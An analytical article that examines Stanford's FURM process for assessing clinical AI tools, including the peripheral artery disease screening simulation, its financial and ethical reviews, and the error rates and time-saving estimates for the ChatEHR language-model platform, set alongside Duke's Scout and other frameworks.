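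The emphasis on impact also addresses a weakness in the PAD plan, which had no numerical threshold for responding to a decline in patient outcomes. But a hospital has to agree on what counts as a benefit before it can decide that a tool no longer provides enough. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that different parts of a hospital often define success in conflicting ways, and that health systems with limited resources may struggle to afford monitoring.

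## What did the first six assessments find, and what was decided?

When Callahan and colleagues released their preprint in February 2024, the Data Science team had completed Stage 1 for six proposed tools, and the Data Science Executive Committee had advanced two of them.

| Tool | Patients affected per year | Financial projection | Main ethical concern | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for PAD | About 1,400 | Independently sustainable | The aim is to miss fewer cases in non-white and non-male patients, but most patients screened would be white | Advanced |
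| Estimating coronary artery calcium from CT scans | About 5,800 | Independently sustainable | Unclear who would act on the scores | Not advanced, no reason given |
| Avoiding emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs external support | Could favor patients who already tend to seek care | Not advanced: nurses too costly for the number of patients reached |
| Screening for heart attacks in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs external support | Other patients could have less access to ECGs (heart tracings) | Not advanced: too few patients |
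| Improving inpatient documentation and coding | About 35,000 | Independently sustainable | Patients could face higher bills | Advanced |
| Identifying hospital-acquired sepsis | About 2,700 | Needs external support | No testing in a clinical setting, and no clear idea of what safety testing would involve | Not advanced: cost of missed cases too high relative to the benefit |

Only PAD screening had been through Stages 2 and 3, so the documentation tool moved into implementation before the team had finished the reports for those stages. Fuller records let a hospital bill for more, so patients might pay more. The extra billing is probably also why the team expected the tool to pay for itself.

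### Why the other tools stopped

The emergency department tool would look for STEMI, a type of heart attack that usually involves a complete blockage of a coronary artery. Callahan and colleagues say the tool would affect too few patients to justify the cost. Using the general estimate of $200,000 to integrate a model, the first-year cost per patient would be about $1,300 for STEMI screening, $140 for PAD screening and $6 for documentation. But $1,300 is not much to pay for catching a heart attack early, so the number of patients means little without an estimate of how much each one would gain. The paper's summary of the six tools covers patient numbers, finances and ethics but has no such estimate. It omits the simulated usefulness, even though the team presents the simulation as one of FURM's main contributions.

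The problem with the cancer tool was the plan for acting on its predictions. The proposers wanted to hire full-time nurses to contact patients with breast cancer, lung cancer or lymphoma, who make up a small proportion of Stanford's cancer patients. The team said that including other cancers could make the project sustainable by spreading the cost of the nurses over more patients.

The reason for stopping the sepsis tool is harder to follow. The team weighed the cost of cases the model would miss, such as longer hospital stays, against the benefit of cases it would catch, and concluded that the project would need outside money. But a hospital already bears the cost of sepsis its staff miss, and the tool adds to that cost only if they become less watchful because they rely on it. Callahan and colleagues do not explain how they accounted for this, and they note that the result depended on the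 performance data available at the time.

They give no reason for the calcium tool. According to Stanford HAI, it would estimate the calcium in a patient's coronary arteries from a chest scan, which could help show whether the patient might benefit from a statin. It had the second-largest number of patients and was projected to pay for itself. The committee may not have reached a decision, or nobody may have agreed to follow up on the scores, as the ethics reviewers had feared.

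### What leaders judged worth pursuing

Callahan and colleagues describe an "emerging pattern" in the projects that leaders considered worthy. These projects would benefit many patients, be financially sustainable (though not necessarily profitable), and raise only ethical problems that the hospital could monitor or fix by changing the workflow.

Financial sustainability matched the decisions most closely. Both tools that advanced were financially self-sustaining, and none of the three that needed support went ahead, though the team says that needing support does not rule a project out. Patient numbers matched less closely, since the sepsis tool would have affected almost twice as many people as PAD screening. The team does not attribute any of the rejections to ethics. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, because two tools picked from the six at random would both be self-sustaining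 one time in five.

Stanford's Christopher Sharp described a broader test of value in January 2026, according to Healthcare Innovation. He said "hard value" includes shorter hospital stays, fewer readmissions and relief for overstretched services, as well as revenue and savings. Stanford uses AI scribes for their "soft value", because they improve doctors' visits with patients, rather than to let doctors see more people. A sepsis tool that shortened stays would have hard value by this definition even if it brought in no new revenue.

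### The PAD simulation

The appendix to the paper contains the PAD reports for all three stages, with the dollar amounts and many other figures removed. The usefulness simulation is the most complete part. It began with a value for each combination of disease and treatment:

| Patient and treatment | Utility |
|---|---|
| No PAD, no treatment | 1 |
| No PAD, medication | 0.95 |
| PAD, medication | 0.9 |
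| Moderate PAD, no medication | 0.85 |
| No PAD, surgery | 0.7 |
| Severe PAD, surgery | 0.68 |
| Severe PAD, no surgery | 0.6 |

Multiplying each value by the patient's remaining years of life gives quality-adjusted years. Over 20 remaining years, medication raises the total for someone with moderate PAD from 17 to 18, and surgery raises it for someone with severe PAD from 12 to 13.6. A healthy person who had an unnecessary operation would lose six quality-adjusted years, but this hardly affects the simulation, which assumes that the specialist always chooses the best treatment. A patient referred by mistake therefore mainly wastes an appointment. Real specialists make some wrong decisions, so the simulation probably understates the harm from false positives.

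The team compared logistic regression, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and a deep learning model. It scored each workflow by relative utility, which is the workflow's gain as a share of the gain possible with unlimited capacity.

In one version of the workflow, nurses review the day's predictions and refer patients directly to the specialist. If the specialist can see two patients a day, the benefit stops growing once the nurses can review about three a day, because the specialist is then fully booked. The nurses' number is slightly higher presumably because they do not refer everyone they review.

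The nurses could follow up with the patients who had the highest scores or choose at random among those above a cutoff. When they started with the highest scores, the three models performed similarly. A hospital in this position would gain more from adding specialist appointments than from improving the model.

In the other version, the primary care doctor sees an alert during the patient's visit and may ignore it. The team also tested a policy of raising an alert for every patient, without using a model. With the specialist again seeing two patients a day, the deep learning model did better than this policy only if the probability of a doctor reading each alert was above 0.4.

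A simplified example shows why. Suppose ten patients visit each day, two of them have PAD, and a model flags four, including those two.

- **Doctors read one alert in five.** Alerting for everyone produces two referrals, and the specialist can see both patients. On average, 0.4 of them has PAD. The model produces only 0.8 referrals, but the number with PAD is still 0.4. The model has saved some appointments that nobody else needed.
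- **Doctors read four alerts in five.** Alerting for everyone produces eight referrals for two appointments, so the specialist still sees only 0.4 patients with PAD. The model produces about three referrals, half of them correct, and the specialist sees about one patient with PAD.

A real model also misses some patients, so when the specialist has appointments to spare, using it can be worse than referring everyone. An accurate model becomes valuable when doctors respond to so many alerts that the specialist has to turn people away.

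Finally, the team compared the two workflows. The nurses did better when they had plenty of time or doctors ignored many alerts, and the doctors did better when they read most of their alerts. The team assumed here that the specialist could see five patients a day, so the earlier thresholds of three patients and 0.4 do not apply to this comparison.

The published report doesn't give the clinic's actual capacity, so it is hard to tell which results apply to Stanford. Over 250 working days, two appointments a day would come to about 500 a year, and five a day would come to 1,250. The team expected the tool to affect 1,400 patients a year. If most of them needed a specialist, appointments would be scarce in either case.

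### Who would pay, and who would be screened

The financial analysts recommended going ahead, but much of the projected margin came from false positives. The hospital earns money from the ankle-brachial index (ABI), a blood pressure test of the ankle and arm, whether or not the patient has PAD. The analysts warned that insurers might object. Much of the revenue would come from cardiovascular surgery on newly diagnosed patients, but the hospital expected to lose money on vascular surgery.

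Profit would also rise if the model flagged more patients, which gives the hospital a financial reason to lower the threshold for testing. But in the simulation, extra referrals can use up appointments that sicker patients need. Callahan and colleagues do not discuss this conflict.

The financial forecast is also inconsistent. In the summary, the team expects the eligible population to decline, which could reduce profits, but in the detailed projection it assumes the population will grow for five years. The expected decline may refer to patients still undiagnosed, who would become fewer as the program found them, though the team does not say so. Either way, the projection was much less sensitive to population size than to the proportion of patients who stayed with Stanford's clinics.

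The equity problem was more serious. The designers wanted to reduce missed diagnoses among non-white and non-male patients, but early data suggested that most of the patients screened would be white. The ethics reviewers asked the team to check whether there would be enough non-white patients to detect benefits or harms in those groups. The team recommended proceeding before it knew whether there would be enough.

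The team's plan for training the model could make this worse. In Stage 2, patients with PAD codes in their records would be the positive examples, and patients with no mention of the disease would be the negative ones. But some patients in the negative group have undiagnosed PAD, and they are the people the tool is supposed to find. If doctors miss the disease more often in women or Black patients, more of those patients' cases will be labeled as healthy, and the model may learn to give similar patients low scores. AUROC would not reveal the error, because the test data are labeled the same way.

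The reviewers raised other concerns that a simulation could not settle. They did not know who would track the tool's use or what standard it would have to meet. Insurers or other parties might take an interest in a prediction once it was in a patient's chart, and a PAD diagnosis might lead to more cardiac procedures, with their own complications. The reviewers based all this only on interviews with the design leads. Other researchers at Stanford had asked physicians and patients about a PAD screening tool in a separate study, *Physician- and Patient-Elicited Barriers and Facilitators to Implementation*, but the ethics report does not use those interviews.

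### A different model in Stage 2

The deep learning model performed best in Stage 1, but the Stage 2 plan specifies a random forest. The team does not explain the change. Stanford researchers had already studied both types of model. *Performance and usability testing of an automated tool* (Ghanzouri, Amal and colleagues, 2022) compared machine learning models with traditional risk scores for PAD.

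The change may have made little difference, because by Stage 3 the team planned to rank patients by risk and send the list to nurses for outreach. In the simulation, the choice of model mattered little when nurses worked from a ranked list. It would matter more if Stanford returned to alerting doctors, since the three models performed quite differently in that workflow. A random forest may also be easier to run and maintain, but that is a guess at the team's reasons.

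### The plan for testing the tool

The Stage 3 plan has two different primary measures for its 12-month comparison of an outreach arm with a control arm. The summary lists appropriate diagnosis together with treatment that follows guidelines, such as a statin, while the detailed design lists a PAD diagnosis alone. The combined measure would be a better test, because a diagnosis does not help a patient who goes untreated.

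The team calls its assignment "randomized", but patients would alternate between the two arms, so staff could predict which arm came next. A medical assistant would first check whether each patient was suitable. If the next place was in the control arm, the assistant could delay a patient who seemed to need help, perhaps without meaning to. The outreach arm would then contain sicker patients, and the study would overstate the number of diagnoses due to outreach.

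Ranking the patients by risk adds a smaller bias. If the first patient on the list goes to outreach, the second to the control arm, and so on, the outreach patient in each pair has the higher score. The difference would be tiny in a long list. The team could fix both problems by taking patients in pairs, confirming that both were suitable, and tossing a coin to decide which one to contact.

Patients in the control arm would stay off the outreach list for "at least 18?" months (the question mark is in the original). Their doctors could still test them for PAD as usual.

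If a shift of more than one standard deviation triggered a review, fixing the model could be slow, because the team would need a full year of new diagnoses to retrain it on recent patients. The team therefore suggested training future versions on ABI results instead of diagnoses. This would also help with undiagnosed patients, because the test can identify PAD that a doctor had never suspected. But only some patients have the test, and the team would need to correct for those who don't.

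### After deployment

*Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025) reports that Stanford switched on a PAD model on 15 May 2025. The workflow had changed again. Staff now ask flagged patients about symptoms, through the patient portal or when they arrive for a visit, and notify the primary care doctor only if they report any. The doctor can then refer the patient to the vascular clinic for an ABI test and follow-up.

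The extra step should reduce unnecessary tests and save specialist appointments. It also limits who can benefit, because only 10% to 30% of people with PAD have the stereotypical symptoms, according to the studies cited in *Physician- and Patient-Elicited Barriers and Facilitators to Implementation*. How many patients the questionnaire excludes will depend on how broad its questions are. The team may have considered this a reasonable tradeoff, since the Stage 3 plan had already noted little evidence for giving antiplatelet drugs to people without symptoms.

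The published simulation does not cover this workflow. It has no symptom questionnaire, and some of its utility values come from a study of screening people without symptoms. The team would need to rerun it with the proportion of patients who answer the questionnaire and the proportion who report symptoms.

As of early December 2026, Stanford does not appear to have published any results from the deployment. Tsering mentions a monitoring plan but no control group, and gives no figures for tests, diagnoses or treatment. It is therefore unknown whether the tool has found more PAD than doctors would have found without it, or whether the financial projection was accurate.

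A larger trial may answer the first question. UC San Diego lists a study of an AI-based PAD screening tool led by Elsie Ross, the vascular surgeon whose earlier work Stanford's team built on. The study is expected to include 7,800 participants but, according to the listing, is not yet accepting patients. Two UC San Diego campuses and the San Diego veterans' hospital will start using the tool at 13-week intervals, in random order. After 52 weeks, ten Stanford clinics, serving as a validation site, will do the same in three groups.

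The trial sends alerts to doctors once a visit begins, so it will provide evidence on how often they respond. Its primary outcome is again the rate of new PAD diagnoses, but the secondary outcomes include new prescriptions, help with quitting smoking and referrals for supervised exercise. The first phase has only three sites, so a change at one of them, such as a new vascular clinic, could be hard to distinguish from the effect of the tool.

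Stanford Health Care's *Evaluation of an Electronic Health Record-based Screening Tool for Peripheral Artery Disease* describes a separate randomized pilot whose main outcome is how many patients have an ABI test within six months. The pilot has 50 participants, according to Veeva's page of the same title, and messages go to the doctors of 25 of them. That may be enough to show whether doctors order tests when they receive a message, but it is far too small to measure an effect on amputations or heart attacks.

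## Does the process work for generative AI and for other hospitals?

FURM suits a model that makes one kind of prediction. It fits generative AI, which produces text, less well, and Stanford was already adapting the process before the 2024 paper came out. The tool that drafted replies to patients' messages used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and had only an ethical review. Callahan and colleagues write that the tool did not need a simulation or a financial projection, and that the partial review let the project move to a pilot.

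They don't explain why. Whether the tool saves time is a question about usefulness, because a clinician has to read and correct every draft. Perhaps the team expected to learn the answer more directly from the pilot than from a simulation.

### Ethical reviews of tools that write

HEAL-AI has published ethics reports on three generative tools. RadiRead helps radiologists write imaging reports, and Copilot, an ambient scribe, turns conversations during clinic visits into notes. The third tool predicts whether the hospital could successfully challenge an insurer's refusal to pay, then drafts the appeal letter. Because this tool also makes a prediction, reviewers still need to ask what staff will do with it. If staff pursue only the appeals that are likely to succeed, some patients could face bills that nobody has contested.

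Char and coauthors describe assessments of a tool that drafts end-of-shift nursing notes and another that writes up visits. The assessments used the same interview process that HEAL-AI uses for predictive models.

Interviews work for almost any kind of tool, but they cannot show how often a draft is wrong. Shah and colleagues describe two 2024 pilots in which Stanford tested that separately. In one, six nurses rated drafts of shift summaries for correctness, completeness, conciseness and potential harm, and only one draft in eight was usable. In the other, two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, though the test covered only 29 patients and three physicians.

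### ChatEHR

Those pilots contributed to ChatEHR, which Stanford staff use in two ways. Automations apply a fixed prompt to a defined set of patient records, and a chat window lets a clinician ask anything about one patient's record.

Automations fit FURM's approach fairly well because the team can build a test set with answers that clinicians have checked, then count what staff do with the results. One automation flags inpatients who may be eligible for hospice care. According to Shah and colleagues, 81% of clinicians' feedback on it was positive, and of the patients they confirmed, staff referred 20% to inpatient hospice. The team estimated that it would save 6,570 hours of staff time a year. But the wider benefit was hard to quantify because Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit, which is the sort of capacity limit that Stage 1 is supposed to find.

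The chat window has no defined workflow. A doctor might ask for a summary of a patient's cancer treatment, then ask what is delaying another patient's discharge. The team has no single output to classify as a true or false positive, no threshold for acting, and no fixed group of staff whose time it could simulate. Shah's team found 849 clusters of medical tasks in the usage logs, and APLUS would need a workflow and a set of values for each one. Standard benchmarks don't solve the problem either, because they cover only the tasks that somebody anticipated.

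Stanford instead combined a narrower test before launch with continuing checks afterwards. The pilot began with 15 users in January 2025 and reached 150 by June. Users often asked for summaries, so the team counted the errors in them. The hospital's leaders reviewed the results in August, and on 9 September the chat window became available to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. Stanford asked users to watch a training video that stressed the need to check answers. When Shah and colleagues wrote their paper, 1,075 people had watched it and become routine users. By July 2026 there were more than 3,400 active users, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

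After launch, the team used software to sort queries by task, collected users' ratings and checked a sample of summaries for errors. The sorting and the ratings are rough sources, because clinicians agreed with the software's choice of medical task 73.5% of the time and only about 5% of users rated any answers.

To find errors, the team retrieved the passages of the patient's record most similar to each part of a summary. They then used a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check whether those passages supported that part. The team called a claim a hallucination if the record did not support it and an inaccuracy if the record contradicted it.

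| | Pilot (July 2025) | After rollout (September–December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Total unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The error rate hardly changed, and the small improvement could have come from a different mix of users or questions. The averages also give a wrong lab value the same weight as a note attributed to the wrong doctor. Some errors may not be real, because a true statement looks like a hallucination if the software fails to retrieve the passage that supports it. Still, an average of two unsupported claims means doctors need to check summaries before relying on them. Shah and colleagues worry that users will check less as they get used to the tool, and plan to add citations linking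 each fact to its place in the record.

They describe ChatEHR as governed through RAIL and supported by FURM, but they do not report a full three-stage FURM assessment of it.

### How much time does ChatEHR save?

Shah and colleagues estimate that the chat window saves about $2.2 million worth of time a year:

100 users × 3 queries × 10 minutes = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, per day

50 hours × $120 per hour × 365 days = $2.19 million per year

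The number of queries is realistic, since the system produced 23,633 responses in the 84 days from 9 September to 1 December, or about 281 a day. The $120 is a median hourly wage for physicians, which is too high for the residents and advanced practice providers who also use the system.

The ten minutes is an assumption. If a query saves five minutes, the annual figure falls to $1.1 million, and if it saves two, to about $440,000. A doctor who spends as long checking the answer as it would have taken to search the chart saves nothing. On the other hand, a query costs only about $0.16 in model fees, so at $120 an hour it needs to save just five seconds to cover them. (That leaves out the cost of the staff who built the system.)

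Duke University Health System has better evidence for a similar tool, Scout. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized crossover trial in seven specialties in which Scout cut task completion time by 37.6%. At that rate, a task would have to take about 27 minutes by hand for Scout to save ten. In a later survey, users reported saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient on chart review. Stanford's assumption of ten minutes falls within that range, but it applies to each query, and a doctor may ask several questions about the same patient.

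Even when a tool saves time, it may not save the hospital money. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that saved minutes often come in fragments too short to use for other work. They estimate that ChatEHR as a whole saves $6 million in its first year, but some of the largest benefits they list come from freeing beds. One automation identifies patients who could move to a unit for less acute care. It saves only about $100,000 in labor, while the 1,700 transfers a year bring in at least $2.4 million in revenue.

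### Does FURM improve decisions?

The published accounts of FURM come mainly from the people who developed it. They show that Stanford's leaders read the reports and advanced two of the first six tools, but not that the leaders would have chosen differently without the reports or that the rejected tools would have failed.

The developers have raised some of these questions. In the slides *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations*, Char asks whether the ethics recommendations help design teams, health systems or patients, and lists how to evaluate generative AI among the remaining challenges.

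Stanford could gather some evidence on whether the reports are informative without much effort. Committee members could write down a provisional decision before reading each report, which would show how often the report changed their minds. A year after each deployment, the team could compare the actual costs, patient numbers and benefits with its projections. Neither test would be as convincing as a comparison with similar hospitals that do not use FURM.

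### The lack of a pass mark

Researchers at the University of Utah have criticized FURM for leaving the final decision too open. In *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, King, Banks and colleagues (2026) accept that Stanford's decisions are well informed but object that FURM has no specific performance test that a tool must pass before deployment.

One proposed test for chatbots and similar tools in public health uses a language model, preferably from a different company than the chatbot's, to generate 100 questions on 25 relevant topics. At least three experts then review each of the chatbot's answers for problems such as harmful false information or biased language. The team also tests the chatbot with off-topic questions. It sets the acceptable level of performance in advance, and if the chatbot falls short, the team revises the chatbot and repeats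 the test.

FURM includes performance tests, with measures such as the false negative rate, on historical data in Stage 2 and on live data in Stage 3. But the paper sets no minimum level of performance that a tool must reach before it is deployed. Callahan and colleagues suggest only that a monitoring plan might set a minimum for use after deployment, below which the team would retrain the model.

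I doubt that a single pass mark would work for every tool, because the same model can be useful in a clinic with free appointments and nearly useless in one without them. The team could still set a standard for each project before it sees the results. ChatEHR would have been a good candidate. The leaders approved the rollout after the pilot found 2.49 unsupported claims per summary, but Shah and colleagues do not say how many would have led them to reject it.

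Passing a test can also make a tool seem safer than it is. Even if all 100 answers in the Utah test were acceptable, the true rate of problems could be as high as 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit), or about eight bad answers a day at ChatEHR's early volume. The rate could be higher if real users asked harder questions than those in the test.

Duke has adopted numerical standards for prompts that clinicians save and share in Scout. An individual can use a saved prompt without further testing but must check every output. To share it with up to about five people, a team must test it on at least five patient cases and achieve more than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance. For 6 to 20 users, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs. Use across the health system requires central approval and continuing checks.

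An inaccurate prompt can pass the first threshold by chance. With exactly five cases, all five must succeed, but a prompt that is accurate only 70% of the time would still meet the accuracy requirement about one time in six. Yeh and colleagues call the thresholds pragmatic and say nobody has independently validated them. By early August 2026, only two of 752 saved prompts were approved for use across the system.

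Expert review can catch errors that a simple score would miss. While testing a prompt for discharge summaries, Duke clinicians noticed that Scout sometimes misread descriptions of medication doses and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible to anyone unfamiliar with how doctors write such notes. Duke changed the prompt so that Scout must copy medication information word for word and must not calculate doses, then applied the rule throughout Scout.

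### Measuring fairness

In the Stage 1 ethical review, interviewers ask whether a model might work less well for some groups of patients, but answering that requires data. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) checked this at Stanford for two models used to identify patients for advance care planning. One was the End-of-Life Index from Epic, which makes the hospital's health record software, and the other was Stanford's own model for inpatients.

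Waiting to see which patients died would have taken too long. The researchers instead asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year (or two years, in primary care). If the doctor said no, the patient counted as someone the model should flag. For each group of patients, the researchers then calculated:

- **Sensitivity**, the share of these patients whom the model flagged.
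- **The observed-to-expected ratio**, which is the number of these patients divided by the number implied by the model's risk scores. A ratio above 1 means that the model's scores were too low compared with the doctors' judgments.

Among cancer inpatients, the Epic model flagged 28 of the 105 cases that doctors had identified, a sensitivity of 27%. For Hispanic or Latino patients whose race was recorded as "Other", it flagged 2 of 22, and for the men in that group, 0 of 13. The observed-to-expected ratio was 3.0 overall, 6.9 for that group and 9.0 for the men in it. Interviews would probably not reveal differences like these.

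The numbers are small, though. Lu and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0% to 0% for the sensitivity among the 13 men, because they repeatedly resampled the same 13 misses. An exact binomial interval would extend to about 25%, close to the model's overall sensitivity. The gap in the observed-to-expected ratios makes chance a less likely explanation. But the model was compared with doctors' opinions rather than deaths, so the doctors may have overestimated these patients' risk.

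The audit also seemed to favor the Stanford model, which had a sensitivity of 89% among cancer inpatients. Doctors could see the model's flags in the health record, and one of the two oncologists who supplied the labels sometimes looked at the flags before answering.

The audit took an average of 115 person-hours in each of three settings, spread over eight to ten months. The researchers thought they could repeat it in about 75 hours. In all ten responses to a survey afterwards, respondents said that a model's performance in subgroups would affect the decision to use it, but the respondents had coauthored the audit. In eight of the ten, they named poor demographic data as a barrier to doing such audits routinely.

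A hospital needs both an audit and an ethical review because they cover different issues. Reviewers can interview patients and staff before a model exists, while an audit requires working predictions, reliable labels and enough patients in each group. An audit that found equal sensitivity across groups would still not show whether patients wanted a conversation about death that was prompted by a software flag.

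### What another hospital would need

FURM takes a lot of staff time. Each stage report takes about two months, and Stanford's team can complete one a month, or 12 a year. A project that goes through all three stages in sequence takes about six months. Rejected proposals also use up capacity. The first six proposals needed six Stage 1 reports, and taking the two successful ones through the remaining two stages would require four more. At ten reports for every two deployments, the team would deploy two or three tools a year, slightly below its goal of three to five.

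Another hospital would also need financial analysts with access to internal data, people who can conduct ethical interviews, and IT staff who know its systems. Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation between departments may be harder to arrange elsewhere. The only part of Stage 1 they can share as software is the simulation, and the rest is limited to guides and playbooks. Char's slides also list whether the process suits hospitals with different resources as an open challenge.

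HEAL-AI offers free material for the ethical review, including an introduction for teams proposing a tool, a template for analyzing interviews, and a tracking sheet. As of June 2026, the interview guides for developers and users, the focus group guide, and the step-by-step summary of the process were still "coming soon". Until those appear, a hospital could start from the sample questions in the FURM paper. If its workflow had only one bottleneck, it could also replace APLUS with a net benefit calculation in a spreadsheet.

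Copying ChatEHR would take much more work, although Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) suggests that it could be a model for other health systems. Shah and colleagues describe about a year and a half of development involving the whole IT department, which already had data scientists working in it.

### Use outside Stanford

FURM has influenced guidance for emergency departments. In 2025, the American College of Emergency Physicians endorsed a framework that *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* (Dash, Macalalad and colleagues, 2026) describes as partly "informed by" FURM. The framework has three stages, "Who & Why", "What & How", and "Impact & Oversight", and includes the same checks on usefulness, finances and ethics. A tool that fails one stage cannot advance until its developers fix the problem.

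The main addition is a check on the company selling the tool. Departments should ask whether it has enough money to support a partnership of several years, whether its team includes a physician who understands emergency care, and how many similar hospitals already pay for the product. Stanford's published process covers these questions in less detail, and they matter more to a hospital that buys most of its AI. Dash also coauthored the FURM paper, so this uptake is only partly independent. The framework is also a set of expert recommendations rather than a report of hospitals using it.

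Callahan and colleagues say FURM builds on three earlier efforts: Duke's Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight framework, the Health AI Partnership's Key Decision Points, and the Coalition for Health AI's Blueprint for Trustworthy AI. They write that existing frameworks already covered choosing projects, testing models, designing workflows and monitoring results. They expected other organizations to add FURM's simulation, financial projection and ethical review to their existing frameworks. That seems more practical for most hospitals than adopting the whole process.

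Duke's handling of Scout shows how such a process can deal with a tool that has no single workflow. The randomized trial ended in December 2025, a security review followed, and the ABCDS committee confirmed the tool in April 2026. Duke opened it to more than 8,000 eligible clinicians in July. Stanford expanded access to ChatEHR about ten months earlier, but Shah and colleagues report no randomized trial of it.
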